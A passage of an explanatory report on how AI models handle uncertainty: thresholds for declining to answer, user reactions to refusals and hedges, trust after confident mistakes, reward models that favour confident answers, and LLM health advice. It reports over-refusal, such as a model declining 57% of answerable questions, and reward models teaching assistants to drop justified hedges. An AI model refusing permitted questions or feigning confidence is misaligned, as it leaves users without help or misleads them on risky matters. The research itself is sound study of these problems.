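| Questions answered | 100 | 80 | 50 |
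| Right answers given | 80 | 71 | 48 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 80% | 89% | 96% |

The 70% threshold removes 11 wrong answers and nine right ones. Raising it to 90% removes only seven more wrong answers, but also 23 more right ones. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, if parents who get no answer call a pharmacist, but it wouldn't be for recipes.

The same pattern appears with real data. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) varied the threshold for withholding uncertain predictions from a system that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Withholding more predictions could reduce errors, but the system then gave predictions for fewer patients.

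Chat models can be far too cautious. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a large version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, would have ranked first on error rate alone. It made up the fewest facts of any model when it answered, but it declined 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer.

### How people react to "I don't know"

Nahar and colleagues measured how refusals affect users. Their 599 US participants each rated 18 responses to questions on topics such as health, law and finance. The AI declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the answers it gave were right. When it declined, some groups saw only a statement that it was unable to answer, while others also saw a brief reason, such as conflicting information.

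People rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a five-point scale, and answers scored almost two points higher on average. Even wrong answers satisfied people more than refusals did, although people recognized that the wrong answers were less accurate than right ones.

Giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when the AI declined two questions. When it declined four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant increase. But overall ratings of the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, so people may tolerate an assistant that sometimes declines even if they dislike each refusal. People with a strong preference for definite answers, however, rated the AI that never declined 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

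Refusals didn't make people think the AI's other answers were more accurate. People were right not to think so in this experiment, because half of those answers were wrong in every group. With a good threshold for refusing, the remaining answers would be more reliable, but the experiment can't show whether users would learn this over time.

### Whether people decide better without an answer

In *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), 108 people read phrases from shoppers' descriptions and decided whether each was about a laptop or a jacket. Software gave them the right label for every clear phrase. For ambiguous phrases, such as a request for quality regardless of brand, it gave one group the right label, another group the wrong label and a third group no label.

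On the ambiguous phrases, people were right 76% of the time with the right label, 69% with no label and 42% with the wrong one. A wrong suggestion therefore did much more harm than a right one did good. If the software's suggestion has a probability *p* of being right, showing it leads to the same accuracy as showing nothing when:

76 × *p* + 42 × (1 − *p*) = 69

This gives a *p* of about 0.79, so on phrases like these the software should stay silent unless it is at least 79% sure, assuming its confidence is well calibrated and people react the same way. The threshold would be lower for questions that people can't answer on their own, because silence would leave them with little more than a guess.

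More than half of the people who saw wrong labels said the suggestions hadn't influenced them. People also rated the software as equally competent and trustworthy whether or not it had declined to label some phrases. With about 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a small loss of trust.

Declining some questions can also change how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions on subjects such as credit cards and retirement. People chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave, and could then change their choice. One group always got advice. The other group saw "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random. Instructions had told this group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help. The researchers measured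 how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, but the five-point drop for everyone else could be due to chance. These people are closer to typical lay users, so there is no clear evidence that occasional refusals would make lay users reject later advice.

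Among the confident people, refusals seem to have worked by preventing a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice. At the start, about 60% of both groups accepted the advice when their own first choice was poor. Later, 67% did so in the group whose AI had declined some questions, compared with 41% in the group whose AI had always advised. People also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, and Wolczynski and colleagues argue that this made them more open to its advice. In their analysis, though, the reduced effort explained only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

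All the advice in the experiment was sound, so greater acceptance of it could not do harm. If an assistant declined the wrong questions and then gave bad advice on the others, the same effect would increase overreliance.

### Partial answers and referrals

Users disagree about how useful a refusal is. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of an assistant that is used for policy and development research and says when it doesn't know an answer. One user said that "I don't know" was "half of the answer", and some took it as a cue to rephrase the question. Another said that if the assistant kept saying it, they would just use Google. For a question about a drug dose, going elsewhere might be the best result if the person found a reliable source.

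An assistant can make a refusal easier to accept by giving the part of the answer it is sure of and directing the user to a source for the rest. For example, it might tell a parent how long to wait between doses of a child's medicine but refer them to the package leaflet for the amount. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which brief refusals frustrated people more than refusals that gave information or redirected them. Their own experiment included only complete refusals, and they leave partial answers to future research.

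Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues found in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* that 97% of 908 chatbot responses to medical questions advised seeing a professional, with more urgent wording for more serious cases. Advice this common has much the same weakness as a fixed disclaimer, unless users notice the change in urgency. The study examined only the chatbots' text, so it can't show whether users notice the change or act on it.

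The experiments on refusals have a similar gap. Participants rated the responses or made the decision themselves, and the researchers didn't measure whether people who got no answer went on to ask a professional. When a parent asks about a sick child, the main reason for an assistant to decline is to get the parent to ask a professional instead.

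## When a warning is worth its cost in trust and usefulness

Even a well-placed warning can lead users to spend time checking the answer, and it may make the assistant seem less competent or less worth using. Whether the warning is worth giving depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a confidence score doesn't measure.

### When an answer is worth checking

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, *r* the share of errors that checking catches, and *c* the cost of checking. A user who doesn't check expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *L*. A user who checks pays *c* but still suffers from the errors that the check misses, for an expected loss of *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when:

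(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the chance of error above which checking pays, *c*/(*r* × *L*).

Suppose checking an answer takes £10 worth of someone's time and catches 80% of errors. If a wrong answer would cost £500, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10/(0.8 × 500) = 2.5%. If a wrong answer would cost £20, the chance of error has to be above 62.5%. An answer with 90% confidence has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the £10 check saves £40 on average in the first case and £1.60 in the second, which makes it worthwhile only in the first.

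Checking is less worthwhile when people often miss the error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, people who opened a link still answered wrongly 63% of the time when Theta was wrong, so *r* was at most 0.37. At that rate, checking the £500 answer pays only if the chance of error is above 5.4%. Checking the £20 answer never pays, because even if the answer were certain to be wrong, checking would save only £7.40 on average. Cheaper checks are worthwhile at lower chances of error. If the assistant shows the relevant sentence from a good source beside its answer and the check costs £1, checking the £20 answer pays when the chance of error is above 6.25%.

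The rule assumes that the confidence is well calibrated and that checking never leads the user to drop a right answer. Bad sources can make the second assumption false. If a check leads the user to drop a right answer 5% of the time, also at a loss of £500, then checking the 90% answer costs another 0.9 × 0.05 × £500 = £22.50. This brings the total cost to £32.50 for a benefit of £40, a net gain of only £7.50.

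### Why one hedging threshold can't suit every question

Many of the systems described so far hedge whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant would hedge an answer at 70% confidence even if an error would lose the user only £20 and the answer isn't worth checking. It would also leave out the hedge at 90% confidence when an error would lose the user £500 and the answer should be checked. Leaving out the hedge is the more dangerous mistake because people assume an unhedged answer is certain.

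The 100 questions used earlier to illustrate selective answering show how much the best policy depends on the stakes. Two of the 50 answers with at least 90% confidence were wrong, as were seven of the 30 between 70% and 90% and 11 of the 20 below 70%. The table gives the user's total saving, after subtracting the cost of checking, if each check costs £10 and catches 80% of errors.

| Loss from each error | Check nothing | Check the 20 below 70% | Check the 50 below 90% | Check all 100 |
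|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £0 | −£24 | −£212 | −£680 |
| £100 | £0 | £680 | £940 | £600 |
| £500 | £0 | £4,200 | £6,700 | £7,000 |

A warning on only some answers leads to the best result only in the middle row. When an error costs £20, the user should check nothing, and when it costs £500, the user should check everything, even the answers the assistant is surest of. That is another reason to tell parents to check a drug dose every time, however sure the assistant is.

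Zhou and colleagues recommend setting different thresholds for different uses, with a looser one for entertainment than for critical tasks. But an assistant often doesn't know the stakes. A question about ibuprofen may come from a parent holding the bottle or from a student writing an essay. Giving confidence as a percentage lets users decide whether an answer is reliable enough for their purpose, and some already think this way. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people's experiences with invented answers, reported trusting an answer fully if a mistake didn't matter but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct.

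### Why frequent warnings lose their value

Raising the confidence threshold for a warning catches more errors, but makes each warning less informative. In the example above, 55% of the answers below 70% confidence are wrong, compared with 36% of those below 90% and 20% of all the answers. Users who keep finding nothing wrong may stop checking, as with a fixed disclaimer. That would be reasonable for low-stakes answers, but the habit may carry over to high-stakes ones.

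Frequency alone doesn't seem to make users ignore warnings. In Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, one group of players had a chatbot that was wrong half the time and hedged only then. These players relied on 7% of the hedged answers in the early rounds and on nearly 1% after 20 rounds. They took the hedges more seriously over time because the hedges were always justified and the game showed them this. Outside an experiment, users rarely get such quick proof that a warning was right.

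### Whether admitting doubt costs trust or earns it

Developers who worry about warnings usually fear that admitting doubt will make an assistant look incompetent. Others argue that admitting doubt earns trust. Most of the evidence comes from research on official statistics and science news.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, people read a short text containing a figure, such as an estimate that the United Kingdom had 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only the figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how uncertain the number seemed and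 how far they trusted it and the people behind it.

The researchers combined the four online experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations, compared with the group that saw no uncertainty:

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

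A range made people a little less trusting of the number, as it should, and left their trust in the source almost unchanged. The verbal statement reduced both kinds of trust more. On the BBC website, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% alone, with the word "estimated", or with that word and a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but neither addition significantly changed trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

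The range told people how far off the estimate might be and the verbal statement didn't, so the table partly compares precise doubt with vague doubt and doesn't show that numbers are always better than words. In the second experiment, doubling or halving the range had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. A single word such as "estimated" preserved trust mainly because people hardly noticed that it expressed doubt.

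A much larger replication in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic gave similar but smaller effects. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, only the verbal statement lowered trust in the number, and neither format affected trust in the source. Neither format raised trust in either study.

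Two reviews of the wider research also find effects close to zero. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the 28 found no effect individually. One weakness is that in 18 of the experiments even the supposedly certain text contained words like "about" or "maybe", according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), but the result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect of 0.12. Users may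 therefore respond slightly better to "I don't have good information on this" than to "experts disagree".

An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting doubt may make a source seem more honest but less competent, and cites a study in which 66% of participants found a source more honest when it discussed uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that reactions also depend on what people already believe. They had predicted that admitting doubt would reduce trust more when the evidence supports a person's existing view, perhaps because it weakens something the person wants to hear.

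The best evidence that admitting doubt earns trust comes from cases where an answer turns out to be wrong. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, describes an experiment with 800 people in which a fictional health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and new evidence later overturned the finding. Admitting uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust. An honest hedge seems to bring little benefit when it is given, but some protection if the answer proves wrong.

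These results may not fully apply to chat assistants. A newspaper reader can blame statisticians for an uncertain figure, but a chat user sees no source for an answer except the assistant. This may be why first-person hedges lowered trust intention in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment while general hedges didn't. Readers can also treat an unemployment figure with a range around it as roughly right, but users can't treat a dose that way if it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

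### What confident mistakes do to trust over time

If hedging works like insurance, its value depends on how much trust a confident mistake destroys. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues measured this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. The questions had invented premises so that nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned the truth.

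For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher on right answers. Another group saw ten such questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. After the five wrong answers, this group bet about five cents on average, compared with seven in the control group, and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%.

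A further experiment varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single mistake had no significant effect on bets. After five mistakes, people eventually judged the AI almost as well as the control group did, but they were still less willing to act on its confidence scores, so they bet less and earned less. People could also bet that the AI was wrong, so the bets measure trust in its confidence scores more than trust in its answers.

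Confident mistakes in one subject also reduced trust in another. When the mistakes were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A user who notices an assistant's confident mistake about a recipe may therefore be slower to believe a correct answer about a medicine.

Needless doubt also lowered earnings. Another group saw five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less than after confident mistakes, but they went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident mistakes and 5.2 in the control group. Players in Zhou and colleagues' game recovered almost completely from needless hedges, but they only had to choose between relying on an answer and looking it up, so their scores wouldn't have dropped if they were still reluctant to bet much. Dhuliawala and colleagues' result is the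 closest evidence that false warnings make later ones less useful, though participants saw only five false warnings in a session of about seven minutes.

### What happens when users never learn the truth

Players in both games learned the right answer after every round, as did participants in the study by Warren and colleagues, which found that trust fell more after confident errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that information. In their first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half of the time or always wrong, and students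 learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about.

The students switched to the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance. The students learned from the adviser's record, but not nearly enough. Those who had seen only wrong answers rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet most still adopted its next answer. The instructions had also told everyone that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, much like the fixed disclaimer under a chat window.

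Among 24 students whose assistant had been right four times, 96% accepted its fifth answer when that answer was false. The group was small, but the result suggests that a warning matters most when an assistant is usually right, because users then have the least reason to expect a mistake.

Jones and colleagues report that people learned to tell a helpful assistant from one told to mislead them only when they were given the truth after each conversation. With that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the misleading one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the helpful assistant had no reliable advantage. An assistant told to mislead people is an extreme case, and an ordinary one might give more clues that it is wrong. But users who ask about medicine, money or law often find out late or never whether the advice was right, so a confident assistant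 may keep their trust because they don't discover its mistakes.

### How trust recovers

Many users who discover a mistake keep trusting the assistant as much as before. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. One participant said trust remained high because the answers were usually very good. Another, shaken by the example in the survey, wondered about giving up ChatGPT.

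An explanation can help trust recover faster after one failure. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of 38 people, trust dropped after a robot let participants down. Among those who got an explanation, it later rose to an average of 7.89, close to its original level. Among the rest, it rose to 6.21. According to earlier research cited in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restores trust after several failures, but showing that the system has improved can raise trust above its original level. Other work cited there found that people considered agents that corrected their own mistakes more capable than agents that made none. If an assistant has told a user the wrong dose, finding and correcting the error is probably better than apologizing for it.

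### Trust in the answer, trust in the system and continued use

A drop in trust can be good or bad, depending on what people stop trusting. A warning is supposed to lower trust in the answer it accompanies. If it also lowers trust in the assistant as a whole, users may reject good answers or stop using it altogether.

In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, an AI's refusal to answer some questions didn't raise people's trust in its other answers or make them think it was more confident in those answers. Warnings could in principle raise trust in the answers that don't carry one, but users may need to be told that an answer without a warning has passed a test.

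There is less evidence on continued use, because most studies measure trust minutes after a single exposure or ask people what they intend to do. We can still calculate how large a drop in use would cancel the benefit of warnings. If each of the assistant's 80 right answers in the £100 row of the table above is worth £50 to the user, 100 questions without warnings or checks bring £4,000 in benefits and £2,000 in losses, a net gain of £2,000. Warnings on the 50 less certain answers add £940 if the user checks all 50, for a total of £2,940. The user could then ask up to about 32% fewer questions and still gain as much as without warnings, even if they get nothing from the questions they no longer ask.

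A developer that counts conversations would see the same change as a loss of up to a third of its traffic. This example is stylized, but it shows how a warning can help users while making the company's usage figures look worse.

### How a preference for confidence reaches developers

People seem to like advisers who commit to an opinion. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants found the LLM more convincing than human advisers. It shared more facts and more often stated and justified an opinion. The study didn't vary confidence separately, so the facts alone might explain the ratings. Zhou and colleagues found a mild dislike of hedges in training data. This dislike also appears in direct comparisons, where human raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

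Even a mild preference can have a large effect once developers train a reward model on it, because that model then scores a huge number of answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem persists in later models. It tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version should score higher. Their accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer had a hedge. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to drop its hedges even where they are justified.

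Fein and colleagues also found a remedy that takes fairly little effort. They recorded a reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in that activity that represents hedging, and they removed that component before the model calculated its score. The models then scored plain answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. The researchers didn't test whether an assistant trained on the corrected scores would hedge better with real users.

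People sometimes prefer an assistant that expresses doubt. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), three annotators compared responses to each of 500 dialogues in five languages. They preferred the assistant to act on what the user liked when it had good evidence of it, and mostly preferred it to ask, confirm or hedge when it was unsure. But those doubts were about the user's own tastes, where a wrong guess is easy to spot. A rater comparing two answers about a drug dose may not know which is right, and will tend to reward the one that sounds better. Developers could reduce this problem by showing raters the correct answer before they choose, so that they can recognize confident mistakes.

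## Health advice

Patients can check an answer about a drug dose against the package leaflet, but they have no similar reference for checking what is causing their headache. The cause has to be judged from facts only the patient can supply, such as how quickly the pain came on, and patients often don't know which facts matter. They may also be frightened and have only minutes to decide whether to call an ambulance. A wrong answer can falsely reassure someone with an emergency, who then stays at home, or needlessly alarm someone with a harmless rash, who then spends the night in a hospital waiting room.

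*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) describes the strain on people who had to be confident enough in an answer to use it but doubtful enough to notice if it was wrong. Four of the 15 participants, all older adults, lost confidence when an answer contained medical terms they didn't know, although unfamiliar terms are a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

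### Lay people assessing symptoms with an LLM

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

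The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the comparison group, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
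| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People using the models did far worse than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

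People who had used GPT-4o had little way of knowing that it hadn't helped, and they were more likely than the comparison group to say they would recommend LLMs to family or friends for medical purposes.

The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better when tested alone, but these named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time in that setting, so most of the accuracy was lost when participants used them. Participants were also acting out symptoms they had read about. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

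### Failures in the conversation

The table shows that GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the whole scenario, but only 65.7% of the time when a participant described it. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never gave the rest. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Earlier experiments on medical questions, such as those by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues, couldn't have detected this problem because every participant saw the same complete question and a ready-made answer.

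A confidence score doesn't make up for a symptom the patient left out, because it describes how likely the answer is to be right given what the patient wrote. Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant the same short message about a bad headache, and ten of them have a bleed around the brain. If the assistant tells them all, with 99% confidence, that the headache is harmless, it is perfectly calibrated. But suppose the headache started suddenly for 20 of the 1,000 people, and nine of the ten people with bleeds are in this group. Asking "Did it start suddenly?" would have separated these 20 people, who have a 45% chance of a bleed, from the other 980, whose chance is about 0.1%.

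The experiment may have included a case like this one. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The scenario was a bleed around the brain, so the advice to lie down could have been fatal.

Other failures came from the models. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two more, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. A confidence score might have flagged some of these mistakes if it had been low when the model made them.

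A better signal could also help people choose between suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were relevant, so people were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Telling them which condition was most likely and which was most dangerous might have improved their choices, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants did look for such signals, and one explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

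### False reassurance and needless alarm

Even an accurate score can mislead a patient about what to do. Most people would take "99% confident that this is harmless" as a reason to stay at home. But if missing a bleed is 500 times as bad as a wasted trip to hospital, the trip is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1/500, or 0.2%. A 99% score leaves a 1% chance, which is five times that threshold. In the headache example, all 1,000 people should go to hospital if the assistant asks nothing. If it asks about sudden onset, only 20 need to go, but one of the 980 who stay at home will have a bleed.

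Current chatbots mostly deal with this by telling nearly everyone to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues took 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors, rated their urgency, and put them to four models in July 2025. When the results for the four models are added together, only four of the 160 responses to high-urgency questions (2.5%) lacked a clear recommendation to see a professional, and 15 of the 308 responses to low-urgency questions (4.9%) told the patient to get help urgently. But three of the four models told most low-urgency patients to see a doctor, even though online advice would have been enough at first.

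This caution didn't clearly reach the users in the Oxford experiment. People who consulted an LLM did not rate their scenario as significantly more urgent than the comparison group did. The patients in the study by Reis and colleagues had described their symptoms to a doctor in writing, using 60 to 75 words on average, which probably gave the models more information than many of the messages in the Oxford experiment did.

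### Whether people notice bad medical advice

If an assistant gives bad advice, usually only the patient is in a position to notice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well lay people notice bad advice, using questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. GPT-3, an early LLM, answered each question, and four doctors judged the accuracy of its answers. In the second of three experiments, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

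| | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and said they were about as likely to follow them. None of the differences in the last two rows was significant. In another experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time.

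However, some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been reasonable, which would make the participants look more gullible than they were. The label covers any answer that scored nine or less out of 12, including one that three doctors rated "maybe" and one rated "yes". The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. When the researchers later compared doctors who knew the source with doctors who didn't, only those who knew rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the human ones.

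In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that people noticed bad advice more often. For each of five health problems, they showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, two right chatbot answers and one wrong one. On average, 23% thought the wrong answer was accurate. The share was lowest for heartburn (11%) and highest for two problems that can be emergencies, chest pain (27%) and a headache with disturbed vision (36%). The wrong answers were probably easier to spot next to two right ones, whereas a patient at home gets only one answer.

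Whether the answers sounded confident or tentative made little difference in this study, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. But the researchers didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and everyone saw the answers in the same order, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one of the three.

Some patients may also find careful advice less convincing. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes interviews with people in urban India, who took short, directive language as a sign of competence because their own doctors talked that way. They found a chatbot less credible when it offered options, and one participant found a chatbot that recommended rest "too passive". If an assistant hedges, these users may switch to one that simply names a drug.

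### The decline of "I'm not a doctor"

Early chatbots often reminded patients that they were talking to a machine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how this changed. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each of 500 common medical questions three times, and counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

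The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the fall could reflect which companies' models the researchers added later. But the share also fell among OpenAI's models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

The disclaimers that remained were rare where patients most needed them. Across all years, they appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health, but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions.

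The same paper reports that the rate of disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the paper's results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model that gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. The other three models from that year gave almost none.

Sharma and colleagues found that disclaimers have nearly vanished, but they deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor. Reis and colleagues found that 97% of responses told patients to see a professional. Models seem to have stopped writing "I'm not a doctor" but kept writing "see a doctor", which is arguably more useful because it tells patients what to do.

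Later studies show that the rate of disclaimers depends heavily on the question. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every answer to 25 written questions about back pain, but in none of their answers to five questions with images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o gave disclaimers in 96.9% of its responses about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found none in answers about mammograms from the model's November 2024 version. Some chatbots therefore still give disclaimers for some medical questions.

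A disclaimer would be more informative if it appeared mainly on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. Across these cases, how often DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer had almost no correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful.

### Telling patients more about the risks

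A longer explanation might work better than a one-line disclaimer, which may give users too little information. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. Everyone saw five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the conversations. The other four groups first read a series of cards describing what can go wrong, with an example of a bad answer on each. The cards covered either the risks of LLMs in general or their risks in health, and two of the four groups also read about why these problems arise.

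The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining the causes made no clear further difference. But people who read the cards felt no more confident about when to rely on an LLM (3.85) than people who saw only the one-line disclaimer (3.97). Among people who already knew more about AI, the cards were associated with greater confidence.

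The cards made people less inclined to prefer an LLM to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis, but not for emotional companionship. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions. It tested general warnings, so it can't show how patients respond when an assistant expresses doubt about a particular answer.

### How HealthBench scores hedging and questions

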